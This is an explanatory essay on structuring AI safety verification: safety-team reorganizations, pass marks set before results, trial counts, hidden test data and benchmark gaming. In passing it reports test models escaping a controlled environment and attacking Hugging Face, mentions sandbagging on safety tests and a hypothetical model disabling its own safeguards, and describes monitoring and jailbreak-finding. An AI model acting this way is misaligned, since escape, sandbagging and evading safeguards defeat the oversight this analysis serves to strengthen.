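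The company went further in July 2026. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reported that it was merging safety and research under a single vice president, Mia Glaese, and that Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety, was leaving. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, explained in a memo to staff that OpenAI was training and releasing models faster than before, which made coordination harder (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI's Head of Safety Is Leaving the Company*). This argument has some merit, because if engineers change a model every week and a separate team needs a month to understand it, the team will always be judging an old version.

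OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. According to *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026), the newspaper said the work continued under senior staff in existing teams, with separate people responsible for biological risk and for cyber risk. Nobody appeared to have lost a job.

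OpenAI disputes this account. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told Constantin's publication. The spokesperson said that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and self-improving AI all reported to the head of safety, Saachi Jain. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report when OpenAI responded. In both accounts, senior specialists handle separate subjects, but the accounts differ on whether those specialists still make up a team.

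CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* reports company president Greg Brockman's argument that OpenAI's technical advances required stronger safeguards, and that the restructuring would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development." His argument is easier to understand given that, weeks earlier, models OpenAI was testing had escaped a controlled environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. A verification team that waits for a release candidate would have been too late to prevent this, whereas someone who works on the training can change the data, the rewards or the test environment before a model causes harm.

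Part of the critics' reply, made by Constantin, was that no single team now had all the evidence. Suppose the biology specialists find that a model gives dangerous advice only when its safeguards are off, and the cyber specialists find that it can sometimes turn off safeguards. Each group might call its own result tolerable, but together the results mean that the model can sometimes turn off the safeguards that block its dangerous advice. If all the specialists do report to one head of safety, she could combine such findings, provided she has the time and staff.

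That would still leave the problem of who the safety teams report to. *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety*, a newsletter commentary on the July merger, notes that they report to Glaese, who reports to the chief research officer. A disagreement between safety and research would therefore go to the person who runs research. Faster releases make close cooperation more useful, as the memo argued, but they also put more pressure on anyone who might delay one.

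Neither side has offered a comparison of results before and after the change. CTech quotes an anonymous source who described "a bubbling sense of anxiety" among the staff, but the source was speaking during a long run of departures, so the remark is weak evidence about this decision. A reporting line also doesn't determine who approves a release, because a company can arrange that separately.

### Helping from inside, judging from outside

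A company can use both arrangements. Some safety staff work within the engineering team and help it build a safer system, while a separate group gives the formal verdict. On the cancer model, an embedded safety engineer might notice in the second week that most of the training images come from one brand of scanner, and get the data team to add images from other brands. A verifier who had no part in that decision would later test the finished model on scans from several brands.

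Some checks only work from inside. One example is the monitoring system that OpenAI expanded after the Hugging Face incident, described in its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token (a small piece of text) it produces, and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators that use more computing power. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting a concern.

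If a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams together. Those teams are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it watches. Paying for monitoring seems easier to justify than relying on a distant team to report faster, because even a prompt report would arrive after the model had acted.

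The three teams don't have the same interests, though. A pause delays the research team's work, and that team helps decide whether the alarm was false. OpenAI doesn't explain what happens when the teams disagree. A company copying the system could let any one of the three pause a run, and require someone outside research to agree before the run resumes.

The same distinction helps with other tasks. When an engineer reports a fault, colleagues can check it themselves, so the engineer's loyalties hardly matter. But a report that there are no serious faults is only as good as the search behind it, and someone who wants to launch may stop searching too soon. The engineering team can therefore take on the work of finding problems with little loss, but people outside it should still be the ones to declare a system free of them.

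| Task | Who should do it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Listing the ways the system could cause harm | Embedded staff, with additions from the verifiers | The engineers know the design but may overlook what they take for granted |
| Repairing and documenting engineering data | Data team, working with embedded staff | Early repairs prevent later retraining |
| Trying to break unfinished versions | Embedded staff | They can fix what they find the same day |
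| Watching training runs and pausing them | Embedded staff | A model can do harm within minutes |
| Clearing a serious alarm | Embedded staff and someone outside research | The engineers lose time while the run is paused |
| Choosing and holding evaluation data | Data team and verifiers | Engineers who see it can build toward it |
| Running the formal tests and interpreting them | Verifiers | A borderline result leaves room for wishful reading |
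| Combining the findings into one verdict | Verifiers | Risks can interact across subjects |

Listing possible harms is the least clear-cut of these. If engineers draw up the list alone, they can accidentally leave out a danger, and then nobody will test for it. The verifiers should draft their own list before reading the engineers' version, so that they don't repeat its omissions.

A mixed design can also end up merging verification into engineering. Embedded safety staff improve the product and often speed up its release, so a company in a hurry has a strong incentive to fill those posts first and leave the verdict to two overworked people. Those two may then rely on their embedded colleagues' account of what the model does and approve what is in effect the engineers' own assessment. Separate hiring budgets would help, as would requiring the verifiers to repeat the most important tests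 themselves.

A safety engineer who has spent a year in an engineering team helping to build a model is no longer neutral about it, and the experiments with buyers' and sellers' agents suggest that trying sincerely to be objective won't restore that neutrality. The engineer therefore shouldn't judge that model, but could judge a different product. While the engineer is embedded, a manager in the safety organization should decide on pay and promotion, even if the engineering lead directs the daily work. Otherwise, an engineer who keeps reporting problems depends for a raise on the person whose schedule those problems disrupt.

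Verifiers can learn the system by sitting in on design reviews from the first month and asking questions. They should report problems and leave the solutions to the engineers, because a verifier who designs a fix will later have to judge whether it works.

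## Setting the pass marks before the results are known

Before the first design review, the product and verification teams have to agree on what counts as passing. For each requirement, they write down a measurement, a pass mark and an operating scope, meaning the conditions under which people may use the system. They also record who may change each entry, and how.

"Finds tumors reliably" is a requirement that no cancer model can clearly fail. A testable version would require the model to miss fewer than 5% of tumors larger than 5 millimeters in chest scans of adults, taken with two named brands of scanner, with two radiologists deciding what counts as a tumor. The data team can then work out which scans to collect.

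The narrow first release that McGregor and Hostetler recommend works only if the developer prevents the system from operating outside its stated scope. For the cancer model, a warning in the manual is not enough, and the software has to reject scans from a third brand of scanner.

Until anyone has seen results, the two teams can change a pass mark together if they record the date and the reason. Once results exist, lowering the mark to let the system through should count as an override and need the same approval. Otherwise a company could claim that it never overrules its verifiers while getting the same effect by lowering the pass mark.

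### Why the number has to come first

People who have just seen a figure tend to make estimates close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. McGregor and Hostetler think anchoring also affects requirements. Companies commonly describe a requirement only in words at the design stage and add numbers after a lot of engineering work. The numbers then drift toward what the available data can measure and the chosen approach can achieve. For example, if the data team has mostly collected data on large tumors, the requirement "finds tumors" becomes "finds large tumors".

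A verifier who sees the score before setting the pass mark can be anchored by it even without a conflict of interest, so a separate reporting line doesn't protect against anchoring. McGregor and Hostetler didn't measure how far AI teams' standards typically drift, but setting the pass mark before the results are known takes little effort.

The drawback of setting pass marks early is that the teams know least then, and may guess a number that turns out to be absurd. It helps to base the pass mark on something outside the project, such as the rate at which radiologists miss tumors of the same size, because that rate doesn't depend on the model's score.

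### How many trials a pass mark demands

The teams should also work out how much testing a pass mark needs before they agree to it. Suppose the cancer model may mark the wrong lung in fewer than 1 in 1,000 scans. If it fails at a rate *p*, and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below *p*, the team needs enough clean trials that a system failing at that rate would have had at most a 5% chance of producing them:

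(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

For a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, *n* is 2,995. Dividing 3 by the failure rate gives a quick approximation, here 3,000.

If the schedule allows only 300 trials and the model passes all of them, the same formula supports a claim of fewer than 1 failure in 100, which is ten times weaker. For a hospital network that runs 200,000 scans a year, the upper limit rises from 200 failures a year to about 2,000. A model that marks the wrong lung once in 200 scans, five times the permitted rate, would still pass all 300 trials 22% of the time.

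The company can then find time for more trials, accept the weaker claim openly, or narrow the scope to uses where 1 failure in 100 is tolerable, such as clinics where a radiologist also reads every scan. It shouldn't report "300 tests, no failures" beside a pass mark of 1 in 1,000 and let readers assume the model met it.

A rule that allows no failures can also reject good systems. A model that fails only once in 10,000 scans, ten times better than required, has about a one in four chance of failing at least once in 3,000 trials. Allowing one or two failures makes this less likely but requires more trials.

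| Failures allowed | Trials needed to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 | Chance that a model failing 1 in 10,000 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 74% |
| 1 | 4,750 | 92% |
| 2 | 6,300 | 97% |

The teams have to choose a row before testing. If they run 3,000 trials and, after seeing one failure, can add another 1,750 to qualify under the second row, a model with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 has about a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%. Each further extension would raise that chance again.

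These figures hold only if the trials are independent and resemble real use. A hundred images from each of 30 patients are closer to 30 trials than to 3,000. Subgroups also need their own count. If a tenth of the scans come from patients over 80, then 3,000 trials without a failure include only 300 for those patients, which supports a claimed failure rate of 1 in 100. Showing that the system misses fewer than 5% of tumors takes at least 59 tumors, with none missed. If one scan in 200 contains a tumor, the data team has to collect about 12,000 scans to find that many.

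### Requirements that resist measurement

This arithmetic doesn't work for some requirements. Nobody can draw a random sample of the people who might one day ask a model for help with a weapon. Tests also miss faults that nobody thought to test for, as happened with OpenAI's April 2025 release of GPT-4o.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its rules for severe risks, makes "measurable" one of five criteria for the dangers the company tracks most closely. OpenAI put some other dangers on a research list, including sandbagging, where a model does worse on a safety test than it could. It plans to find a way of testing that overcomes sandbagging, or else to assume a cautious upper bound on what the model can do. It also wrote that it would halt further development if a model reached the most dangerous level of biological, cyber or self-improvement ability, until it had specified adequate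 safeguards. Any company can borrow that idea by agreeing at the start not to release a model if a measurement is missing.

A pass mark can sometimes be a comparison instead of a score on an absolute scale. In February 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, set itself a goal for finding jailbreaks, which are ways around a model's safeguards. By January 2027, its own findings were to match or beat everything that outsiders found through its public reward program. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met the goal in October after comparing its automated system with several months of outsiders' findings. Anthropic had set the comparison and the deadline before the work was done. But it also graded the result itself, and whether its findings were "more substantial in aggregate", the test it used, is a matter of opinion.

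If neither a default nor a comparison works, the company can give experts the power to block a release. It has to settle the details in advance, because an expert who first objects in launch week can seem to be inventing a new requirement. The record should list the experts, the question they will answer, what they will see and how many objections block the release. For the cancer model, three radiologists from outside the company might each use it on 50 cases and then say whether its explanations would mislead a tired colleague. They should write their answers separately, before they discuss the model or see its test scores, so that neither influences their answers.

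The number of objections needed to stop a model matters. Suppose each radiologist has a 60% chance of spotting a real problem and a 10% chance of objecting to a sound model, independently of the others. If one objection is enough, the panel stops 94% of bad models but also 27% of good ones. Requiring two lowers those figures to 65% and 3%. One objection seems the better rule when a fault could kill someone, as long as the objector has to say what evidence would resolve the objection, so that the solution team has something to work on.

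### When a rival releases first

A company can also lower a pass mark for reasons unrelated to its own system. OpenAI announced in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it may adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first rigorously confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and assess that the change didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

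This makes some sense. If anyone can already get a dangerous ability from an unguarded model, strict safeguards on another model may inconvenience customers and stop few attackers. The promise to announce any change also rules out making one quietly.

However, OpenAI would judge these conditions itself, at a time when it might be losing customers to the rival. A second poorly guarded model can also add to the danger, for example by giving attackers an alternative if the first developer fixes its safeguards. If every developer adopted such a clause, each could lower its safeguards to just above the level of the least careful one. A company that wants this flexibility could write down the lower mark before a rival releases anything, so that it isn't choosing the number under pressure. OpenAI expected to keep updating the framework, so anyone relying on the clause should check its current wording.

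### Anthropic's 2026 revision

Anthropic went further and rewrote its whole policy. It had used capability thresholds, which work like pass marks in reverse. A model that reaches one needs stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 (February 2026) separated what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it wouldn't commit to following alone. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund called this the policy's most significant update yet.

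Anthropic (2026) said the thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial didn't settle the question either, partly because stronger models were available by the time such studies ended. Governments had also been slow to act, and one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. Anthropic considered defining those requirements loosely enough to comply with them, but thought this would defeat their purpose.

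Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that Anthropic had abandoned many commitments, including one not to proceed if that would be dangerous. Holden Karnofsky, who wasn't at Anthropic when it made those commitments, advocated the change. Mowshowitz reports that Karnofsky thinks the specific commitments were a mistake and prefers aspirational goals.

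Ambiguous results make pass marks harder to set, but a company can keep them by treating "we can't tell" as a fail. Anthropic says it added the relevant safeguards in such cases. The argument about competitors is separate, because it concerns what to do after a clear fail. Anthropic still promises to delay if it has a significant lead in highly capable models, or if all its competitors at that level have strong safety measures. The promise doesn't cover a close race against a careless rival, when the temptation to go ahead is greatest, although Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

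The wording of the thresholds has also kept changing. One threshold concerns AI doubling the pace of AI progress. In April 2026 Anthropic specified that this meant progress in AI's overall capabilities, not researchers' productivity. In July it added that steady or slowing progress wouldn't count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. Each change ruled out a reading that would have made the threshold easier to reach. Anthropic described the April change as mostly a clarification and said the threshold had been hard to pin down.

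In notes on its policy, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that in 2024 it finished a round of tests three days after the three-month limit, and then extended the limit to six months to avoid rushed work. The reason is plausible, but an outsider can't easily tell whether the longer limit is a better rule or just a more convenient one.

By August the doubling threshold was close. Brinsa reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that Anthropic publicly described the speedup as "not yet by a factor of 2", but wrote in a private version of the same report that the true figure was plausibly above 2. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low but thought the models might already have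 crossed the threshold. On November 10 Anthropic stated in a securities filing, quoted by Zinner in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

In 2024, Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance, saying that the most accurate ones changed too often and that predefined tests could miss new risks. A company can allow for this by fixing the acceptable level of risk in advance and letting the verifiers replace a test, provided they do so before seeing its results. If a definition has to change late, they can apply both the old and new wordings and publish both verdicts.

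On December 2, 2026, Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4, in effect since July 8, as its latest policy. The company can be stricter than its rules require, and it was in late November. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), it postponed its next training run by at least six weeks, to January. It will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successors, although its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had recommended 60 to 90 days. He said the company would extend the postponement if it wasn't satisfied with its safety and security progress by January. Whoever judges that progress will need a measure that the company wrote down before then.

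## Keeping the test data away from the people who build the model

A pass mark agreed in advance can still mislead a company if its engineers can practice on the test. Even if they never train a cancer model on the test scans, the score becomes a poorer guide to how well the model will work on the patients a hospital treats next year if they see which scans it got wrong or keep submitting versions until one passes.

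McGregor and Hostetler quote Russell and Norvig's AI textbook, which advises engineers to lock the test data away until they have finished, and to obtain a completely new set if they then want to improve the model. But engineers can't work for months without a score to aim at. The four-team scheme gives them a practice test, called the evaluation proxy, and withholds the real one.

### Building a practice test and a real one

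McGregor and Hostetler advise the data team to make the proxy first and then construct the evaluation data independently. They expect that a company without a proxy will end up using its evaluation data for engineering. For the cancer model, the procedure could go like this:

1. The data team builds the proxy from the written requirements and gives it to the solution team, along with the rest of the engineering data.
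2. Other members of the data team collect evaluation scans from hospitals that contributed nothing to the engineering data. They don't tell the solution team which hospitals these are or how they chose the scans.
3. They check that no patient appears in both collections, and hand the evaluation scans to the verification team only.
4. The solution team sends over a trained version of the model, and the verifiers run it on their own machines.
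5. The verifiers report whether the version met each requirement, and log the attempt.

The independent collection, the secrecy about the method and the restricted handover all come from McGregor and Hostetler. Using different members of the data team is an extra precaution, because data staff who work with the engineers every day could accidentally reveal details of the hidden scans.

The proxy follows the same requirements as the evaluation data but isn't a copy of it. Some companies simulate the proxy, which lets engineers produce new practice cases quickly, and collect the evaluation data from the real world. McGregor and Hostetler think the difference between the two also leads to sturdier products. In one of their examples, a filter that scores how toxic comments are gave 86% to a comment containing the word "stupid", but only 2% once the word had a period in the middle. If engineers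 get the list of misspellings in the evaluation data, they can fix them one by one, and the filter will still miss the next trick that users invent. They are more likely to solve the general problem if they have to think up their own list.

A proxy can also be too different from the evaluation data. If version after version scores 95% on the proxy and 80% on the evaluation data, the engineers are working toward the wrong target. The data team should then rebuild the proxy from the requirements, without copying evaluation scans into it.

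The verifiers also have to decide how much to tell the engineers after a failure. If they report only that the model failed, they reveal as little as possible about the test but don't help anyone fix the model. If they add that it failed on patients over 80, the engineers know where to look but also learn something about the test. One compromise is to give the details to the data team, which can collect new scans of older patients for the engineers to use and replace that part of the evaluation data before the next attempt. The engineers can then work on the problem without the scans that the model got wrong.

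### Scope, edge cases and past incidents

A random sample of ordinary cases will contain few of the situations that cause harm, so the data team has to look for those deliberately.

Scope data covers conditions in which the system should not operate. McGregor and Hostetler describe a robot in a shopping mall that fell down an escalator and struck a person. Its developers needed data that marked escalators as out of bounds to test whether the robot recognized one and stopped. For the cancer model, scope data might include scans of children or scans from an unapproved brand of scanner. The model passes if it rejects them.

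Edge-case data covers inputs just inside that scope. The navigation app Waze once directed drivers in Los Angeles to roads that had unusually little traffic because the area was on fire. Its developers could make the app route people around wildfires or declare wildfires out of scope. In both cases they would need wildfire data, to test the new routes or to test that the app stopped giving directions when it should.

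Incident data records failures that have already happened, and the verifiers rerun these cases on every new version. If nobody saved the original inputs, the data team can construct similar ones. McGregor and Hostetler withhold the incidents from the engineers and put comparable cases in the proxy. That may be difficult, because the engineers usually have to investigate a failure to repair it. Once they have studied an incident, the company can treat it as engineering data and have the data team make new variants for the formal test.

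The verifiers should report results on past incidents separately from the overall accuracy. If these incidents make up a fifth of the test, the average no longer estimates how often the model will fail in ordinary use.

### How a test wears out

If the pass mark in the earlier example were 82%, every version should fail, because each is 80% accurate. But each would have about a 6% chance of getting at least 820 of the 1,000 test items right by luck.

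If the solution team submits 20 such versions, and their scores are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − (1 − 0.06)²⁰ ≈ 0.71

One of the team's 20 versions will probably pass, even though it is no better than the other 19 and the verifiers have reported only "pass" or "fail".

Real versions share many of their errors, though, so a version is likely to fail if the one before it failed. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) noticed that the 50 best submissions to a contest on the website Kaggle had highly correlated scores. The table shows how much the correlation matters, assuming that it is the same for every pair of versions and that scores follow a bell curve.

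| Attempts | Chance of a lucky pass if scores are independent | With a correlation of 0.5 | With a correlation of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| 5 | 27% | 19% | 14% |
| 20 | 71% | 38% | 22% |
| 100 | over 99% | 61% | 32% |

Even at a correlation of 0.8, 20 attempts make a lucky pass more than three times as likely as a single one.

A company can compensate by raising the pass mark. To keep the 80% model's total chance of passing at 6% over 20 independent attempts, the company would have to raise the mark from 82% to 83.5%. But a good model with a true accuracy of 83% would then pass a single attempt only about 35% of the time, compared with 81% before. A larger test would fail fewer good models. With 4,000 items and the original pass mark, the 80% model would have less than a 2% chance of passing at least once in 20 independent attempts.

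The problem gets worse when engineers use each score to decide what to try next. Blum and Hardt describe an attack on a hidden test with yes-or-no answers that requires no knowledge of the task. The attacker submits random labels many times, keeps the submissions that scored better than half, and combines them by taking a majority vote on each item. The vote adds up their small advantages over chance. With 4,000 hidden labels and 500 submissions, the combined entry should score about 58% on the hidden test, but it would still score 50% on new items.

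Few engineers would do this on purpose, but a team follows much the same procedure when it makes many small changes, keeps the ones that raised the score and combines them. Some of those changes do improve the model, but the team can't tell which ones from the score alone.

### Giving the engineers less to learn from

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder to make this kind of learning harder. It shows a new score only if the score beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. If the margin is one percentage point and the previous best is 80%, a version that scores 80.6% gets "80%", and so does one that scores 60%. A version that scores 81.3% gets "81%", because the Ladder also rounds the result. The engineers can't accumulate tiny chance improvements because they never see them.

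Blum and Hardt proved that with *k* submissions and *n* test items, the Ladder's error grows no faster than (log *k* / *n*)^(1/3), ignoring a constant. On a leaderboard that shows every score, their attack produces an error that grows with √(*k*/*n*). Going from 100 to 10,000 submissions makes the attack's error ten times as large but raises the Ladder's bound by only about 26%.

Choosing the margin takes some care, so Blum and Hardt also offer a version that calculates it from how much two submissions differ. On a test of 1,000 items, the margin is about one percentage point if one submission is right and the other wrong on 100 items, and about half a point if they differ on 25.

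They tried this version on a simulated attack with 4,000 hidden labels. The ordinary leaderboard gave a badly inflated score, whereas the Ladder's error stayed within what chance would produce. They also reran 1,785 real submissions from the Kaggle contest and got almost the same ranking as the original, which suggests the Ladder does little harm to honest competitors. It doesn't show that the Ladder would have helped them, because there was little overfitting in that contest.

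The Ladder can keep a separate record for each entrant, but that works only if no entrant uses several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculated that the amount of test data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Five engineering groups in a company that submit separately and share their results are effectively one entrant with five accounts, so the verifiers should keep one record for the whole product.

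*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposed another method, the reusable holdout. (A holdout is test data that engineers keep out of training.) The engineers query the holdout only through a program, which compares the model's accuracy on the training data with its accuracy on the holdout. If the two are close, the program returns the training figure, and the engineers learn only that the holdout figure is similar. If they are far apart, it returns the holdout figure with random noise added. After it has done this a fixed number of times, it stops answering.

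The proof also works if some other estimate replaces the training figure, so a company could use the proxy score. With a threshold of about four points, if a model scored 82% on the proxy and 80% on the hidden data, the engineers would see 82%. If it scored only 74% on the hidden data, they would see something close to 74% and lose one unit of their budget. They could keep asking for as long as the proxy score stayed close to the score on the hidden data.

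Dwork and colleagues tested the idea on random data, where no model can truly do better than 50%. They had 10,000 hidden examples with 10,000 attributes each, and picked attributes that seemed to predict the label in both the training and the hidden data. A model built from 500 of these scored over 63% on the hidden data. When they used the reusable holdout instead, it gave a valid estimate of the model's accuracy. In a second experiment, where 20 of the attributes were related to the label, they could still find a good model using the reusable holdout.

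The experiments used looser settings than the proof requires. Suppose a company wants 95% confidence that 100 answers are all within four percentage points of the truth, with a budget of ten. The theorem would then require about 86 million hidden examples. The method may work with far fewer, as it did in the experiment, but the company would be relying on experience rather than the guarantee.

Neither method is enough for a final verdict. The reusable holdout can return "82%" for a model whose true accuracy is 80%, so the model could pass an 82% pass mark when it should fail. The Ladder limits what engineers learn from each attempt but doesn't stop one of 20 attempts from scoring well by luck. Both are better suited to guiding development. For the verdict, the solution team should choose one version, and the verifiers should run it on data that played no part in the choice.

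A small company can limit the number of attempts instead of using the software. The two teams might agree on three attempts per set of evaluation data, with only "pass" or "fail" reported for each requirement. An exact score on 1,000 items has 1,001 possible values, so it can reveal about ten times as much information, in bits, as a single pass or fail.

### Baidu's 200 submissions to ImageNet

A limit on test submissions fails if a team can get around it. ImageNet, a contest in which computer programs label photographs, allowed two submissions a week. According to an announcement by ImageNet (2015), a team from the Chinese company Baidu used at least 30 accounts to submit at least 200 times between November 2014 and May 2015, when the rules allowed about 48. In March the team submitted more than 40 times in five days.

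The organizers explained that such a team can gain a "small but potentially significant advantage" by picking the best of several very similar versions, and can also choose its research methods by looking at the test results. They told the Baidu team that its results were not directly comparable with anyone else's, and asked it not to use the test server or enter the contest for 12 months. Baidu's Ren Wu apologized for what he called a mistake, and the team added a note to its research paper.

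McGregor and Hostetler call this cheating, while the organizers more carefully described it as a violation of the rules. The extra submissions had the same effect on the score whatever the team intended. The organizers had set a sensible limit, but it was easy to exceed with 30 accounts, and the organizers noticed only after more than five months. A verification team can enforce a limit more easily because it runs the tests itself and can count every attempt, no matter who requested it.

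### Private versions on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ranks language models by showing users two anonymous answers to their own question and asking which is better. Since users keep bringing new questions, a company can't simply memorize the test, but it can still submit many versions of its model.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta tested 27 private versions on the site before releasing its Llama 4 models, or 43 including those on a separate leaderboard for images. A company didn't have to publish the scores of all its versions and could release only the best one.

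To see how much this could help, the researchers submitted two identical copies of a model under different names. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. The researchers also submitted two versions of a larger model, both of which had looked good in internal tests. Those versions scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

Arena replied that the gap between the identical copies was within the expected statistical noise. That is true, since each score had a margin of error of around 20 points. But that noise gives a company that submits two copies and publishes the better score an advantage over a company that submits only one.

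The size of the advantage is less certain. Singh and colleagues report two different results from their simulations, a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions in the summary and about 50 points from testing 20 in the main text. Arena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread of scores arbitrarily. It put the bias at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said the bias fades as new votes come in.

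Arena's estimate looks reasonable for versions that are equally good. With 3,000 votes each against evenly matched opponents, the scores would have a standard error of about 6 points, and the best of 50 versions would score about 14 points above the average. Larger gains would have to come mostly from real differences between the versions. Arena argues that helping companies find their best model is good. Singh and colleagues would answer that only some companies got that help. Arena says any company may test as many versions as the site has room for, and its policy on unreleased models has been public since March 2024.

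Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which had models on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this. Arena was defending its product.

Arena and Singh's team nearly agree on a remedy. Arena promised to label a score "provisional" if a company had tested more than 10 versions at once, until the released model had collected another 2,000 votes. Those votes play no part in choosing the model, so they remove the bias. A company with a fixed set of 1,000 scans doesn't receive new data continuously, so it has to collect a second set. Singh and colleagues also wanted Arena to publish the scores of all versions, including withdrawn ones, and to cap the number a company can test at once, perhaps at three. A verification team can similarly report the number of attempts next to the final score, so that readers can tell whether a model reached 83% on the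 first attempt or the 19th.

### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems created by the research group Epoch AI. When OpenAI presented its o3 model in December 2024, the model scored just over 25% on these problems (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI had paid for the problems, but its funding became public only that day.

In January 2025 a post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, complained that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about the funding. They had signed confidentiality agreements and been told not to discuss the problems by email, so that the questions wouldn't leak to AI companies. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then confirmed that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had access to the questions and solutions, except for 50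 problems, for which it would receive only the questions. Epoch was still finalizing those 50, so it could not yet use them to check o3's score.

Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch apologized in a reply to the post. He said that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the arrangement earlier, and that OpenAI had made a "verbal agreement" not to train on the problems. An OpenAI researcher denied that the company had trained on them or used them to guide the development of o3. Epoch's lead mathematician thought the score was legitimate, but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it before running its own test.

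There is no evidence that OpenAI broke its promise. However, commenters on the post pointed out that a promise not to train on the test data doesn't stop a company from running the test on many experimental models and keeping the methods that score best, which also makes the test less reliable. Besiroglu's reply mentioned only training. As in the merger of data and solution teams that McGregor and Hostetler warn about, outsiders have to trust the engineers' account of how they used the test.

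Fifty problems are also too few to detect a modest advantage. Suppose a model can solve 25% of the problems, and Epoch compares its scores on the 250 that OpenAI can see in full and the 50 that it can't. Chance alone would produce a gap of more than 13 percentage points about one time in 20, so the comparison would probably miss a five-point gain from OpenAI's access.

McGregor and Hostetler suggest that independent "evaluation authorities" should hold the test data and run the tests for a whole industry. An independent organization ran FrontierMath, but the organization's customer owned the data. A developer that hires an outside evaluator should therefore settle in writing who owns the test items, who can see the answers, and whether the developer may run the test itself. The evaluator should publish those terms with the first score.

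### When a language model has already seen the questions

A language model learns from enormous amounts of text, much of it from the internet. If somebody posts a test question and its answer online, the model may learn both, and its engineers may never notice. Researchers call this contamination. Unlike the cases above, it can happen without anyone submitting anything twice.

Keeping the questions off the internet helps but isn't enough, because a verifier has to show them to the model. Singh and colleagues point out that when a company runs its model on its own servers, it can collect every question that Chatbot Arena sends. An outside evaluator who tests a model on the company's servers also gives the company the questions, although not the answers. A verification team can avoid this by running the model on machines that the engineers can't access. If it has to use the company's ordinary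 service, it should at least have someone outside the solution team confirm that the service isn't storing the questions.

A model can also score higher on a test after training on questions that only resemble those in the test. Singh and colleagues trained versions of a model on different mixtures of data and tested them on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 questions in the style of Chatbot Arena. With no Arena data in the mixture, the model won 23.5% of its comparisons. When Arena data made up 70% of the mixture, it won 49.9% but improved little on other kinds of tasks. Arena objected that ArenaHard uses an AI model as the judge and doesn't represent the live site. The objection matters less for a company's own tests, which are usually fixed too.

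This result also suggests that if the data team draws the proxy from the same source as the evaluation data, the engineers can raise the formal score considerably by fitting the style of the questions. The evaluation data should therefore include some material from a source the proxy doesn't use.

Verifiers can check for contamination by changing the names and numbers in a question and working out the new answer. A model that can solve the problem should do about equally well on both versions, while one that has memorized the answer will do worse on the altered version. This works well for arithmetic but less well for open-ended questions, where a small change can make the task harder.

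Keeping the test secret also means that fewer people can spot mistakes in it. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that an update in June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing another 12. By then Epoch had made 12 of the problems public, and OpenAI still had exclusive access to part of the collection. The errors aren't evidence of contamination, and very hard problems would probably contain some errors even if Epoch had published them all. But a company whose own data team is the only one checking the answers should expect some to be wrong, and should ask outside experts to work through a sample before the first formal test.

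Wrong answers in the answer key can occasionally help detect leaks. If a model gives the same wrong answer as the key on a problem where no sensible method leads to it, the model has probably been exposed to the key.

### Replacing the test data

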